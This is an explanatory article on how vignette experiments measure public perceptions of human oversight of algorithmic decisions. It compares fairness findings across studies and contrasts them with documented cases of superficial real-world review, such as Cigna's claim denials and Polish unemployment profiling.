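# Validity of vignette experiments on human oversight of algorithmic decisions

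## How vignette experiments on human oversight work, and what makes them valid

In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly vary details of a short written scenario and compare readers' answers. Researchers in psychology, law and computer science use the method to learn how people react when an algorithm helps decide on a loan, a school place or a police search. Many of these experiments concern human oversight, popularly called "a human in the loop". Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person makes, approves, checks or can reverse a decision that an algorithm helps produce. In human review, which is one form of oversight, a person re-examines the algorithm's output before the decision takes effect or on appeal.

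Most of what researchers believe about public acceptance of human oversight comes from vignette experiments. Participants usually have no personal stake in the case they read about. It is unclear how far the findings apply to decision subjects, who have a lot at stake when a bank or an agency makes a real decision about them.

### A refused loan in two versions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether review by a bank employee makes an automated refusal seem fairer. The researcher writes this text:

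> Imagine that you have applied to your bank for a loan of €10,000 to replace your car. On the bank's website you entered your income, your debts and your repayment history. A computer program assessed your application. [Sentence A or B goes here.] The bank refused the loan.
>
> A: The program alone made the decision, and no employee looked at it.
>
> B: An employee of the bank reviewed the program's result before the decision became final.

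The example is invented, but it resembles real studies. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a fictional loan approval process. The descriptions varied in whether they included human oversight, an explanation and a right to contest the decision, and in whether the loan was for a holiday or a home.

The researcher recruits 800 people online, and software randomly assigns each of them to read version A or version B, with equal probability. The two groups should therefore differ only by chance in age, income, past refusals and opinion of banks. Both groups then rate how fair the bank's decision procedure was, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) used a scale of this kind for decisions by public authorities.

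The oversight effect is the difference in an outcome between an algorithm with human oversight and the same algorithm alone. If the average rating is 3.6 in group A (algorithm alone) and 4.1 in group B (with oversight), the effect is 0.5 points. Whether chance could easily produce such a gap depends on the size of the groups and the spread of the answers. For their sensitivity analysis, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed groups of 400 and a standard deviation of 1.55 points. The standard error of the difference is then 1.55 × √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 0.11, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.29 to 0.71, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. With only 100 readers in each group, the standard error doubles to 0.22, and the study would miss a true half-point effect more than a third of the time. A small study that finds no oversight effect is therefore weak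 evidence that none exists.

Half a point is about a third of a standard deviation. This is an average, so group B's version could have made every reader answer slightly more favorably, or it could have raised the answers of one reader in eight by four points and had no effect on the rest. The experiment as described cannot show which happened, because nobody reads both versions.

It also matters whether a claim is about the level of the ratings or the difference between versions. "People find reviewed loan refusals fairly acceptable" is about the level (the 4.1), while "Review makes refusals seem fairer" is about the difference. The level is less reliable when each person reads only one version, because readers have nothing to compare it with. Aguinis and Bradley (2014), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, warn that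 ratings made without a reference point may not reflect what people really think, and they recommend giving every reader ample background. Showing each person several versions provides a comparison but also makes it easier to guess what the researcher is after. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach mixed the two designs by showing each participant only one kind of procedure, but in three settings (predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees) in random order.

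The choice of comparison group also affects validity. Yurrita and colleagues note that most studies of perceived fairness have compared an algorithm with a human decision-maker. This comparison does not measure the effect of oversight, because a bank employee who decides without an algorithm is not overseeing one.

### Fairness, trust, acceptance and behaviour

The seven-point question above measures only one of several outcomes that summaries of this research tend to run together.

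| Outcome | What it concerns | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | How the bank reached the decision | "How fair was the procedure?" |
| Outcome fairness (also "distributive") | Who gets what | "Did you deserve to be refused?" |
| Trust | Confidence in the system or the institution | "Would you rely on this bank to judge applications correctly?" |
| Acceptance | Willingness to see the procedure in use | "Should the bank decide on your applications this way?" |
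| Behaviour | What people do | The applicant appeals, complains or goes to another bank |

The same person can answer the questions in the column differently. An applicant with heavy debts may think the refusal was deserved and still resent that no employee looked at the file. Another may rate the reviewed procedure as fair and appeal anyway, because there is now a person to appeal to. For a bank that hoped review would reduce appeals, the second applicant's rating is a good result and the appeal is a bad one.

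In the research on which Yurrita and colleagues draw, procedural fairness covers whether people could state their case and influence the result, whether the procedure was consistent, unbiased, accurate and ethical, and whether someone could correct a mistake. Human review may make mistakes easier to correct but reduce consistency, since two employees can treat the same file differently. If a study asks only one question about "fairness", these effects can offset each other without the researcher noticing. Yurrita and colleagues therefore measured procedural fairness separately from overall fairness and from informational fairness, which is whether people received an adequate account of the decision. Organisational psychologists add interpersonal fairness, which is whether people were treated with respect.

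Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 empirical studies and found that both the concepts and the measures of fairness varied widely. Some computer scientists used "procedural fairness" to refer only to which personal data an algorithm takes in, while social scientists usually meant something broader, such as whether decisions are consistent and open to revision. Two papers that both report an effect on procedural fairness may therefore have measured different things.

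Acceptance is easier to define. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want the procedure used for decisions that affected them personally, and for the public at large. These questions are closer to policy than a fairness rating is, but they still measure only what people say they would want.

The outcome of the case affects all of these ratings, because people tend to judge a procedure as fairer when it has gone their way. This is known as outcome favourability bias. In the loan vignette, everyone is refused, which holds the outcome constant. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach instead told participants nothing about how any particular case turned out. Either choice keeps the outcome from distorting the comparison between versions, but the loan study's findings cover only refusals, and perhaps review matters less to people who got the money.

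### Four kinds of validity

*Internal validity* is whether the detail that the researcher varied caused the difference in answers. It comes mostly from random assignment, but careless wording can undermine it. If sentence B had read "an experienced employee spent two days reviewing the result", the half-point might come from the experience, the two days or the employee. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach guarded against this by describing the algorithm in identical words in every version that had one. The comparison can also be spoiled if more readers give up halfway in one group than in the other.

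*Construct validity* is whether the scenario and the questions represent what the study claims to be about. Random assignment can establish that sentence B raised the ratings, but not what readers took sentence B to mean. Some will picture a loan officer going through the file with a calculator, while the review at the actual bank may consist of an employee clicking "confirm" on two hundred refusals a day. In that case, the study has measured reactions to something the bank does not offer. Researchers also define human oversight differently. Yurrita and colleagues reserve the term for a set-up in which people identify and correct an algorithm's possible mistakes. In one of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's versions, a police officer usually relies on the algorithm alone and only sometimes analyses the case. Both fit the definition of human oversight above, but an average over the two would not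 describe either one.

*External validity* is whether a finding holds for other people, settings, versions of the treatment and outcomes. The four can fail separately, so it pays to check each:

- People. The 800 readers are probably crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform. Applicants whom banks have turned down before may care more about review, or may have stopped believing in it.
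- Settings. A half-point effect for a car loan at a commercial bank need not appear when a welfare office stops a benefit, or when the same bank operates in a country where people trust banks less.
- Treatments. Sentence B describes review before the decision takes effect. Review on appeal, or by a committee, is a different treatment and could have a different effect.
- Outcomes. An effect on rated fairness does not establish an effect on trust, and still less on the number of customers who complain.

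*Ecological validity* is how closely the study situation resembles the real one. A real loan applicant has waited for the answer and needs the car, while a reader of the vignette spends a minute or two on a few sentences and feels no disappointment. Researchers can make the study more realistic, for instance by building a mock bank website or filming the scene, but Aguinis and Bradley found that fewer than 6% of vignette studies in management journals used video.

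Ecological and external validity are different, though people often treat them as the same thing, and a study can have one without much of the other. A realistic mock website tested on students at one university has fairly high ecological validity but may tell us little about anyone else. A bare paragraph of text is unrealistic, yet the difference between its two versions might match the difference among real applicants almost exactly. Lack of realism is a reason to check a finding but does not by itself refute it, although critics of vignettes sometimes write as if it did. Aguinis and Bradley report a fair point from these critics, that a vignette study can establish that an effect is possible without establishing that it occurs outside the study.

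### Why researchers use vignettes anyway

The main advantage of vignette experiments is control. Banks that use human review differ from other banks in their customers, prices and refusal rates, so a survey comparing their customers could not isolate the effect of the review. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one sentence in the vignette and keeping the rest the same.

Vignette experiments also cost less than most field studies of lending would. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach paid their 1,598 participants $1.50 each for about eight minutes with the scenarios, or about $2,400 before platform fees.

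The third reason, and the hardest to get around, is access. Vignettes can describe systems that nobody has built or could ethically assign to people at random. In the fully automated version of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's policing scenario, an algorithm orders bodily searches of everyone in a small area of a city and no officer can override it. No police force should test such a system through random assignment. Aguinis and Bradley make the same case for sensitive topics in general, giving the example of workplace romances that end in harassment complaints. They also concede that hypothetical scenarios are unlikely to produce natural responses where the real decision carries heavy pressure, as in a company merger. In research on oversight, the decisions that researchers may not randomise tend to be those with the most at stake, where an imagined case is the weakest substitute. Economists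 call the resulting error hypothetical bias.

### The legal provisions that rely on human involvement

The question matters in practice because two European laws address human oversight. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) establishes the principle that people should not be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, but when a lender relies on a contract or consent to fully automate a decision, Article 22(3) entitles the applicant to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

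Neither provision depends on the public liking human oversight. A reviewer who catches errors is worth having even if applicants never notice. But officials and companies have to choose what kind of oversight to provide, and research on perceptions informs that choice. For example, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach use ratings to predict behaviour, concluding that algorithmic aids under a high degree of human control are likely to reduce the risk of litigation.

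Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The loan case falls under the earlier date because systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing industry federation Leaseurope explains in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

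Article 22 applies today, but its wording is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate package of changes to the GDPR. According to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), the package would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments sit, appeared to drop that change. The Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026, but White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament still had to agree on its own before talks between the institutions could begin.

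## What vignette studies report about human oversight

Vignette experiments suggest that some forms of human involvement make algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but people often cite them as evidence for the broader claim that a human in the loop has this effect. In the study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, readers rated decisions by public authorities about half a point fairer on a seven-point scale when an official always analysed the case before deciding than when an algorithm decided alone. Two other experiments described the human's role differently and found no clear gain in perceived fairness.

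The popular version also runs together five claims:

- (a) People rate full automation as less fair than a human decision.
- (b) Adding a person to an algorithm raises the ratings.
- (c) The gain depends on who has the final say.
- (d) The gain depends on the domain, such as policing or lending.
- (e) Oversight matters less than the outcome of the case, or than a right to contest it.

Claim (b) is the oversight effect itself, and evidence for (a) does not establish it.

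### Full automation compared with a human decision

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 4,250 people in Germany read official notices about three applications: a refugee's request to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's application to a master's programme. In the human version, an official had signed the notice. The automated version had no signature and opened with a statement that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated both the decision and how the authority had treated the applicant. On the average of the two ratings, automated decisions scored 0.42 points lower on a seven-point scale.

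Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a smaller gap of 0.25 points between an official working without an algorithm and an algorithm working alone. The gap came entirely from the school admissions and refugee matching scenarios. In the policing scenario, the officer scored 4.51 and the algorithm 4.50. They suspect that repeated abuses of police authority had reduced participants' trust in human officers. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021), in which black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested few black people worked in the local force. People's preference for human decisions may therefore depend on which humans they imagine making them.

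Other studies find no gap, or the opposite one. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) found that students considered university admissions fairer when an algorithm decided than when a committee did. Araujo and colleagues (2020) found similar ratings for humans and algorithms overall, but higher ratings for algorithms when the consequences were severe. *Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Lee in which people preferred human managers for hiring and work evaluation but were indifferent about who scheduled shifts. Research on schools and universities is also mixed, according to *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of junior high school students. It describes an experiment in which undergraduates could not reliably tell who had graded their essays, but lost confidence in their marks when they learned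 that an AI had graded them.

The outcome of the case may explain part of the disagreement. *For Me or Against Me?* reports six experiments on decisions within organisations, in which participants considered unfavourable decisions fairer when an AI made them. They saw the AI as unemotional, and the difference in perceived fairness shrank when the researchers drew attention to biases in AI. But the outcome cannot be the whole explanation, because Henning and Langenbach's daycare notice was also a refusal and readers still preferred the signed version. The results may differ because those readers were judging a stranger's case, whereas *For Me or Against Me?* concerns decisions about oneself, and a rejection may hurt less when no person has passed judgement.

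Claim (a) holds on average for the administrative decisions in the two Max Planck studies, with a gap of a quarter to half a point, but it is not a general rule about how people see algorithms.

### Adding a person to the algorithm

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested two forms of oversight. In both, the official could overrule the algorithm. In the high-involvement version, the decision would "never be based on the computer algorithm alone", and the official analysed every case in depth. In the low-involvement version, the official analysed only some cases in depth.

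The average rating was 5.20 for high involvement, 4.84 for low involvement and 4.64 for full automation. The oversight effect was therefore 0.56 points for high involvement and 0.20 for low involvement. Each difference has a standard error of about 0.095, inferred from the study's regression, which gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.38 to 0.75 and 0.02 to 0.39. Even the larger effect is modest. A randomly chosen reader from the high-involvement group would give a higher rating than one from the full-automation group about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

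Participants also rated how accurate each procedure seemed. High involvement again scored highest, at 5.2, compared with 4.83 for full automation. Controlling for these ratings reduced the advantage of high involvement over an official without an algorithm from 0.25 points to 0.11, but barely changed the penalty for full automation. This suggests that people like the combination partly because they expect fewer mistakes, and dislike full automation for some other reason. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main comparison because the researchers did not randomise beliefs about accuracy. Participants who considered a procedure fair may have rated it as accurate for that reason.

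Kern and colleagues found an oversight effect in a much better sample of 3,930 people, recruited at random from the general population by a German survey panel. Each respondent rated four scenarios, set in a bank, a workplace, the prison system and an employment agency. In the fully automated version, a computer program decided, for instance, whether a job seeker would receive a support measure. In another version, the program made a recommendation and an employee made the final decision. In a third, the program only supplied data, which the employee compared with data on other job seekers before deciding. On average, respondents considered the version with a recommendation fairer than full automation and about as fair as the version in which the program only supplied data.

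Having a human decide also mattered a lot to some respondents and little to others, which the average does not show. The respondents were more sceptical than Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's American crowdworkers. Most of their answers fell in the lower half of a four-point scale, whereas the crowdworkers' average ratings were all above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. The two studies therefore found oversight effects in the same direction but differed on whether people consider such procedures fair.

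Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found the largest effect, in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They asked 223 people about a city that uses an AI system to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the system's output led directly to a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the system's output and decided whether to send the letter. The civil servant's involvement raised fairness ratings by 1.25 points on a seven-point scale, more than twice the effect of high human involvement in the study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach.

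There are two reasons to discount that figure somewhat. First, the researchers had registered predictions about how able and benevolent the decision-maker would seem, but their analysis of the effect on fairness was exploratory. Second, they asked about fairness last, after participants had answered 17 questions about the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity and explained their ratings in writing. This may have led participants to judge the whole procedure by who was in charge.

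Two experiments found no significant effect of human oversight. In one, reported in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that the platform was testing an algorithm for awarding its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Participants submitted their worker ID and were told that they had passed or failed. The researchers assigned these results at random and explained this afterwards. Some participants read that the algorithm made the final decision, while others read that staff then considered its decision "on a case-by-case basis". Among the 579 people in the analysis, staff review raised the fairness rating by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.31.

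In the experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, a fictional applicant called Kim was refused a loan. Half of the versions described a fully automated process. In the others, the AI system decided alone when its confidence was high, and a bank employee made the final decision when it was low. Oversight had practically no effect on perceived procedural fairness (p = 0.95). The researchers' Bayes factor gave moderate evidence for no effect, as the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as under the alternative they specified.

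| Study | Setting | The person's part | Participants | Gain in rated fairness over full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, high involvement | Policing, schools, refugees | Analyses every case, then decides | 1,598 US crowdworkers across four versions | 0.56 points |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, low involvement | Same | Can overrule, sometimes analyses the case | Same | 0.20 points |
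| Kern and colleagues | Bank, workplace, prison, employment agency | Decides after a recommendation | 3,930 people in Germany, random sample | Positive on average (four-point scale) |
| Yurrita and colleagues, 2025 | Illegal holiday rentals | Evaluates flagged cases, then decides | 223 crowdworkers | 1.25 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Qualification for crowdworkers | Considers each decision | 579 US crowdworkers | 0.09 points, not significant |
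| Yurrita and colleagues, 2023 | Loan refusal | Decides when the AI is unsure | 267 crowdworkers | About zero |

Small samples do not fully explain the conflict. To compare the studies, we can divide each effect by the standard deviation of the ratings. On this scale, high involvement has an effect of about 0.36 in the Hermstrüwer and Langenbach study (interval 0.24 to 0.48). The interval for Wang and colleagues runs from −0.09 to 0.21. If about half of the loan study's participants read each version, its interval extends roughly 0.25 on either side of zero. Both null results therefore count against an effect as large as 0.36 in their own settings, but they are compatible with the low-involvement effect of 0.13.

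Wang's participants and the readers of Kim's case knew how the case had turned out, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, and Kern and colleagues, described only procedures. Knowing the result may leave people less interested in how the decision-maker reached it. The studies also used different measures, and the loan study averaged seven items on procedural fairness. In an exploratory analysis, none of these items rose, and consistency and lack of bias fell slightly, so offsetting gains and losses do not explain the loan study's null result.

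### Who has the final say

The holiday-rental study attributes the conflict to the division of labour. According to the study, the human supervised the algorithm in the earlier experiments that found no effect. In the holiday-rental study, the algorithm advised a human, who made the decision, and participants may have seen this as more effective.

This fits most of the evidence. The employee in Kern and colleagues' recommendation version also makes the final decision, as does the official in the high-involvement version. In the loan study, by contrast, many applications would never reach a person. The paper suggests that people may see a decision-maker as either human or not human, and count an AI system with occasional human back-up as not human. Participants asked for more human involvement in their written comments (75 of 267), whichever version they had read, and 13 wanted a human to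 make every final decision.

Wang's experiment fits less well. The staff in its vignette considered each decision individually, which sounds more thorough than checking doubtful loans, but ratings hardly changed. Participants did not learn from the vignette whether staff analysed the evidence themselves or how often they changed a result.

Formal authority also cannot explain the results of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach. Their official can overrule the algorithm under both low and high involvement, yet ratings are 0.36 points higher under high involvement. The only difference between the two conditions is how often the official analyses the case. Moving from full automation to low involvement, which adds both the power to overrule and an occasional analysis, raises ratings by only 0.20 points. Nearly two thirds of the total gain therefore comes from the official analysing cases more often.

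Claim (c) therefore needs rewording. The evidence suggests that the gain depends on how much of the decision the person makes, and the power to overrule the algorithm is only one part of this. None of these experiments isolates the effect of that power, for example by comparing two officials who both analyse every case but only one of whom can overrule the algorithm.

Results differ on whether people prefer an assisted human to one who works without an algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants preferred the assisted human by 0.31 points. Kern and colleagues found no preference on average, although their respondents rated the recommendation above the mainly human procedure in the bank scenario. The two studies' comparison groups differ, because even the mainly human procedure in Kern and colleagues' German survey included a computer program that supplied data. Simmons (2018), whom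 Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite, found no difference between a judge who made bail decisions with the help of a "computer program" and one who did not.

Results can also depend on whether participants compare the options or see only one. Nagtegaal (2021) tested public employees' reactions to management decisions. Yurrita and colleagues (2025) report that, for complex tasks, these employees preferred a combination of human and algorithm to a human alone when they saw both options, but not when each person saw only one. Such a comparison cannot explain the preference that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found, because each of their participants read about a single procedure.

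### Whether the gain depends on the domain

The averages from Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's three scenarios show why it is important to keep the oversight effect apart from the preference for humans over machines:

| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugee matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official or board without an algorithm | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Human with high involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
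| Human with low involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

The advantage of a human alone over an algorithm alone ranges from 0.01 points in policing to 0.45 in school admissions. The oversight effect of high involvement hardly varies across domains, at 0.52, 0.59 and 0.58 points. Readers who trusted a police officer no more than an algorithm still preferred the two together. In this study, the domain clearly affects claim (a), but there is little sign that it affects the gain from oversight.

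Kern and colleagues reach a different conclusion. Their respondents objected to full automation most strongly in decisions about jobs and early release from prison, and the gap between the algorithm and the mainly human procedure was narrower for banks. The choice of domains may explain the disagreement. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked only about decisions by public authorities, whereas Kern and colleagues' German survey also covered banks and private employers. The same explanation would fit the results of the loan study, which found no effect, and the holiday-rental study, which concerned a city government and found a large one. But those two experiments also gave the human different tasks, so we cannot tell which difference mattered.

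Kern and colleagues suggest that people want more human involvement when more is at stake, but they did not measure how serious respondents thought each decision was. The loan experiment tested this more directly. Participants rated a home loan as more serious than a holiday loan, with an average of 1.70 against 0.38 on a scale from −3 to 3, but oversight made no detectable difference for either loan. This is weak evidence because there were only about 67 people in each combination of loan and procedure, so the difference between the two oversight effects has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation.

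Three or four scenarios are a poor basis for conclusions about domains, because each differs from the others in many ways. For example, a board decides in the school scenario, while a single officer decides in the other two. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge that this could be why human decisions did so well in the school scenario.

### Compared with the outcome, reasons and a right to contest

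Wang and colleagues compare the effects of oversight and outcome most directly. Participants who learned that they had failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points lower than those who had passed. That difference was more than ten times the estimated effect of staff review, and more than twice the effect of showing that the algorithm made far more errors for some demographic groups than others (0.40 points). Even people who had expected to fail gave lower ratings when they did.

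The estimated benefit of review was also 0.42 points smaller for people who had failed than for people who had passed. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. If the difference is real, review is less reassuring to people who have failed, even though they would have more reason to ask for it.

However, the outcome does not necessarily matter more than oversight. In the holiday-rental experiment, involving a civil servant added 1.25 points, more than failing took away in Wang's experiment. The scales and scenarios differ too much for a precise comparison, but oversight could plausibly matter more than the outcome where the human does more.

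The argument for contestability is based on the loan experiment. Some participants read that Kim could not request a review because the bank wanted to process applications quickly. Others read that Kim could raise objections and submit new information, which the same AI system would then assess. A third group read that Kim could ask a human to make a completely new decision using the existing information. The right to contest accounted for 14% of the variance in procedural fairness that the other factors left unexplained, while oversight of the original decision accounted for less than 1%.

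Part of that effect comes from how procedural fairness was measured. One of the seven questions was whether the decision could be corrected, and answers to it rose when Kim could appeal. This does not account for the whole effect, because participants also rated Kim's chance to be heard higher when an appeal was possible, although still below the midpoint. On a scale from −3 to 3, the rating was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an appeal to the AI system and −0.65 with an appeal to a human.

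The result suggests that readers valued the chance to appeal more than having a human hear the appeal. It does not show that people prefer appeals over human oversight, since an appeal to a human is itself a form of oversight. The two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly in procedural fairness. The kind of appeal mattered only in an exploratory analysis, where it affected how ethical the process seemed. According to the paper, this is a possible sign that people want a human to handle the review.

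Lyons and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result when they asked people to compare several appeal processes. According to Yurrita and colleagues, Lyons's participants considered a process fairest if it accepted new information, and cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who carried it out. However, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), also cited in the loan study, tested several appeal designs and found that none made the decisions seem fairer.

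In the loan study, explanations had a strong effect on informational fairness but only a partial effect on procedural fairness, mainly by making the process seem more consistent. The prediction about oversight concerned procedural fairness. These results do not show that explanations do more for fairness than oversight does, because the main tests used different outcomes.

Henning and Langenbach did not test human oversight of an algorithm, but their study allows a cleaner comparison between giving reasons and having a human decide. Some notices gave no reasons, while others explained the authority's decision in that particular case. These explanations raised ratings by 1.22 points for automated decisions and 0.82 points for human decisions, narrowing the gap between them from 0.58 points to 0.17. An automated decision with individual reasons therefore scored about 0.64 points higher than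 a human decision without any. With individual reasons, the gap practically disappeared for university admissions, but a significant gap of 0.26 points remained for daycare places.

In another version, the notice added only that the decision followed the applicable regulations. This statement contained no information about the applicant's case, yet it raised ratings by 0.30 points for automated decisions and 0.39 for human ones. Both increases are larger than the 0.20 points that low human involvement added in the study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach. A small increase after a sentence about a human reviewer could therefore come from the sentence's reassuring tone, regardless of what readers believe the reviewer does.

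## Checking what participants were told about the human review

The loan vignette tells readers that an employee reviewed the program's result before the decision became final. It leaves at least six facts about the review open:

- Time. The employee may have spent twenty minutes on the application, or two seconds.
- Information. They may have read the whole file and phoned the applicant, or seen only the program's score.
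- Expertise. The employee could be an experienced loan officer or a temp.
- Authority. Some employees can approve the loan themselves, while others can only pass the case to a manager.
- Incentives. The bank may count how many files each employee clears, or demand a written explanation from anyone who disagrees with the program.
- Reversal rate. Out of every 100 refusals that employees review, they may change thirty or none.

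To check a vignette against real review, a researcher can establish these facts from the bank's records and interviews with staff, mark which ones the vignette states, and ask readers what they assumed about the rest. Suppose readers guess that the employee spent ten minutes and that employees change 20 refusals in 100, but the bank's figures are 40 seconds and 3 in 100. The vignette then lacks construct validity for that bank.

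Even carefully written vignettes leave some of this open. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's high-involvement policing scenario specifies the officer's expertise, information and authority, but not how long the analysis takes, what the officer's superiors reward or how often the officer departs from the algorithm's assessment. Participants answered four questions after each scenario, none of them about what they had assumed on these points. The low-involvement version is even less specific, since an officer who "sometimes" analyses the case might do so one time in three or one time in fifty.

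### Review as organisations practise it

Two documented cases show how little a review can involve, even when a qualified person formally makes the decision.

The first comes from American health insurance. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, an algorithm checks whether the company accepts the test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a company doctor for rejection. The news organisation ProPublica, which examined internal Cigna records with The Capitol Forum, reported that the company's doctors rejected over 300,000 claims this way during two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 rejections at a time in about ten seconds.

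One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February of that year. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

Compared with most vignettes, this is strong oversight, because the reviewers were doctors and a rejection required their signature. But former employees said the doctors did not open the patient's file, and Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to pay routine claims faster.

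The Cigna records do not show how often doctors overruled the algorithm, but there is a figure for Poland, where software sorted unemployed people into three groups between 2014 and 2019. The groups had different obligations and access to services such as training and subsidised jobs, and people in the third group had no right to any of the regular programmes. An employment agency caseworker made the final decision, but staff corrected fewer than 4% of the classifications, according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025).

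*Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes software that recorded every change caseworkers made. Caseworkers were supposed to type in their reasons if they disagreed with the software, but they didn't have to justify agreeing with it. Agreeing therefore took less effort than disagreeing, in agencies that were already short of staff.

A low reversal rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because an accurate algorithm would give them little to correct. In Poland, however, accuracy is an unlikely explanation. The ministry adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others. The law required the groups to reflect people's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that the ministry did no statistical analysis to match the groups to those needs.

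The reversal rate also doesn't capture all of the caseworkers' influence on classifications. They entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions that determined the classification, and sometimes used those answers to influence the result. A caseworker who disagreed with the software could therefore get a different classification without officially overruling it. Most vignettes on human review have the person act after the algorithm has produced its result, which would misrepresent this part of the Polish system.

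We can't infer from these two cases what review is usually like, because journalists are more likely to write about a 1.2-second review than a careful one, and the Polish system ended seven years ago. But the cases show that a reader's guess can be far off, since a reader who imagines a Cigna doctor spending ten minutes on a claim overestimates the time by a factor of 500.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

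Even reviewers who take more time may not protect decision subjects as well as those subjects might expect. Participants who approve of human review may assume that the reviewer would notice and correct discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether professionals do this.

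The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. To measure how well the applicants would work, they had them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To measure how reliably the applicants would repay a loan, they gave each one 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. An investment tripled this money, and the applicant decided how much to send back to the lender.

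The researchers then used the results to train AI systems that recommended applicants. The "fair" systems used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" systems also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair system and a third had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. It averaged €6.00 in human resources and €4.40 in banking. The researchers warned the participants with a generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

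Despite this warning, participants followed the discriminatory systems as readily as others followed the fair ones. Neither group followed the advice closely. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, rather than automation bias, the tendency to accept their output uncritically.

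The discrimination still affected the results. Participants who decided alone favoured women over comparable men. With a fair system this preference disappeared, and with a generic one it reversed. The generic systems also led participants to discriminate against Italians. Participants' own preferences also influenced their decisions, about equally with a fair system, a generic one or none. So overseers can reject a large share of a system's recommendations and still pass on its bias.

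This was a game with small payments, and choosing between two strangers differs from checking a bank's refusal of one applicant. In follow-up workshops, participants considered the set-up relevant to real situations but criticised the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the recommendations. The interviews with 13 volunteers offer suggestive evidence about incentives. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

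A vignette could use the sentence "A human makes the final decision with the help of an algorithm" to describe either these professionals or the Polish caseworkers. The professionals went against nearly half of the system's clear recommendations, while the caseworkers changed fewer than one classification in 25.

### Other beliefs that change when readers hear of a human

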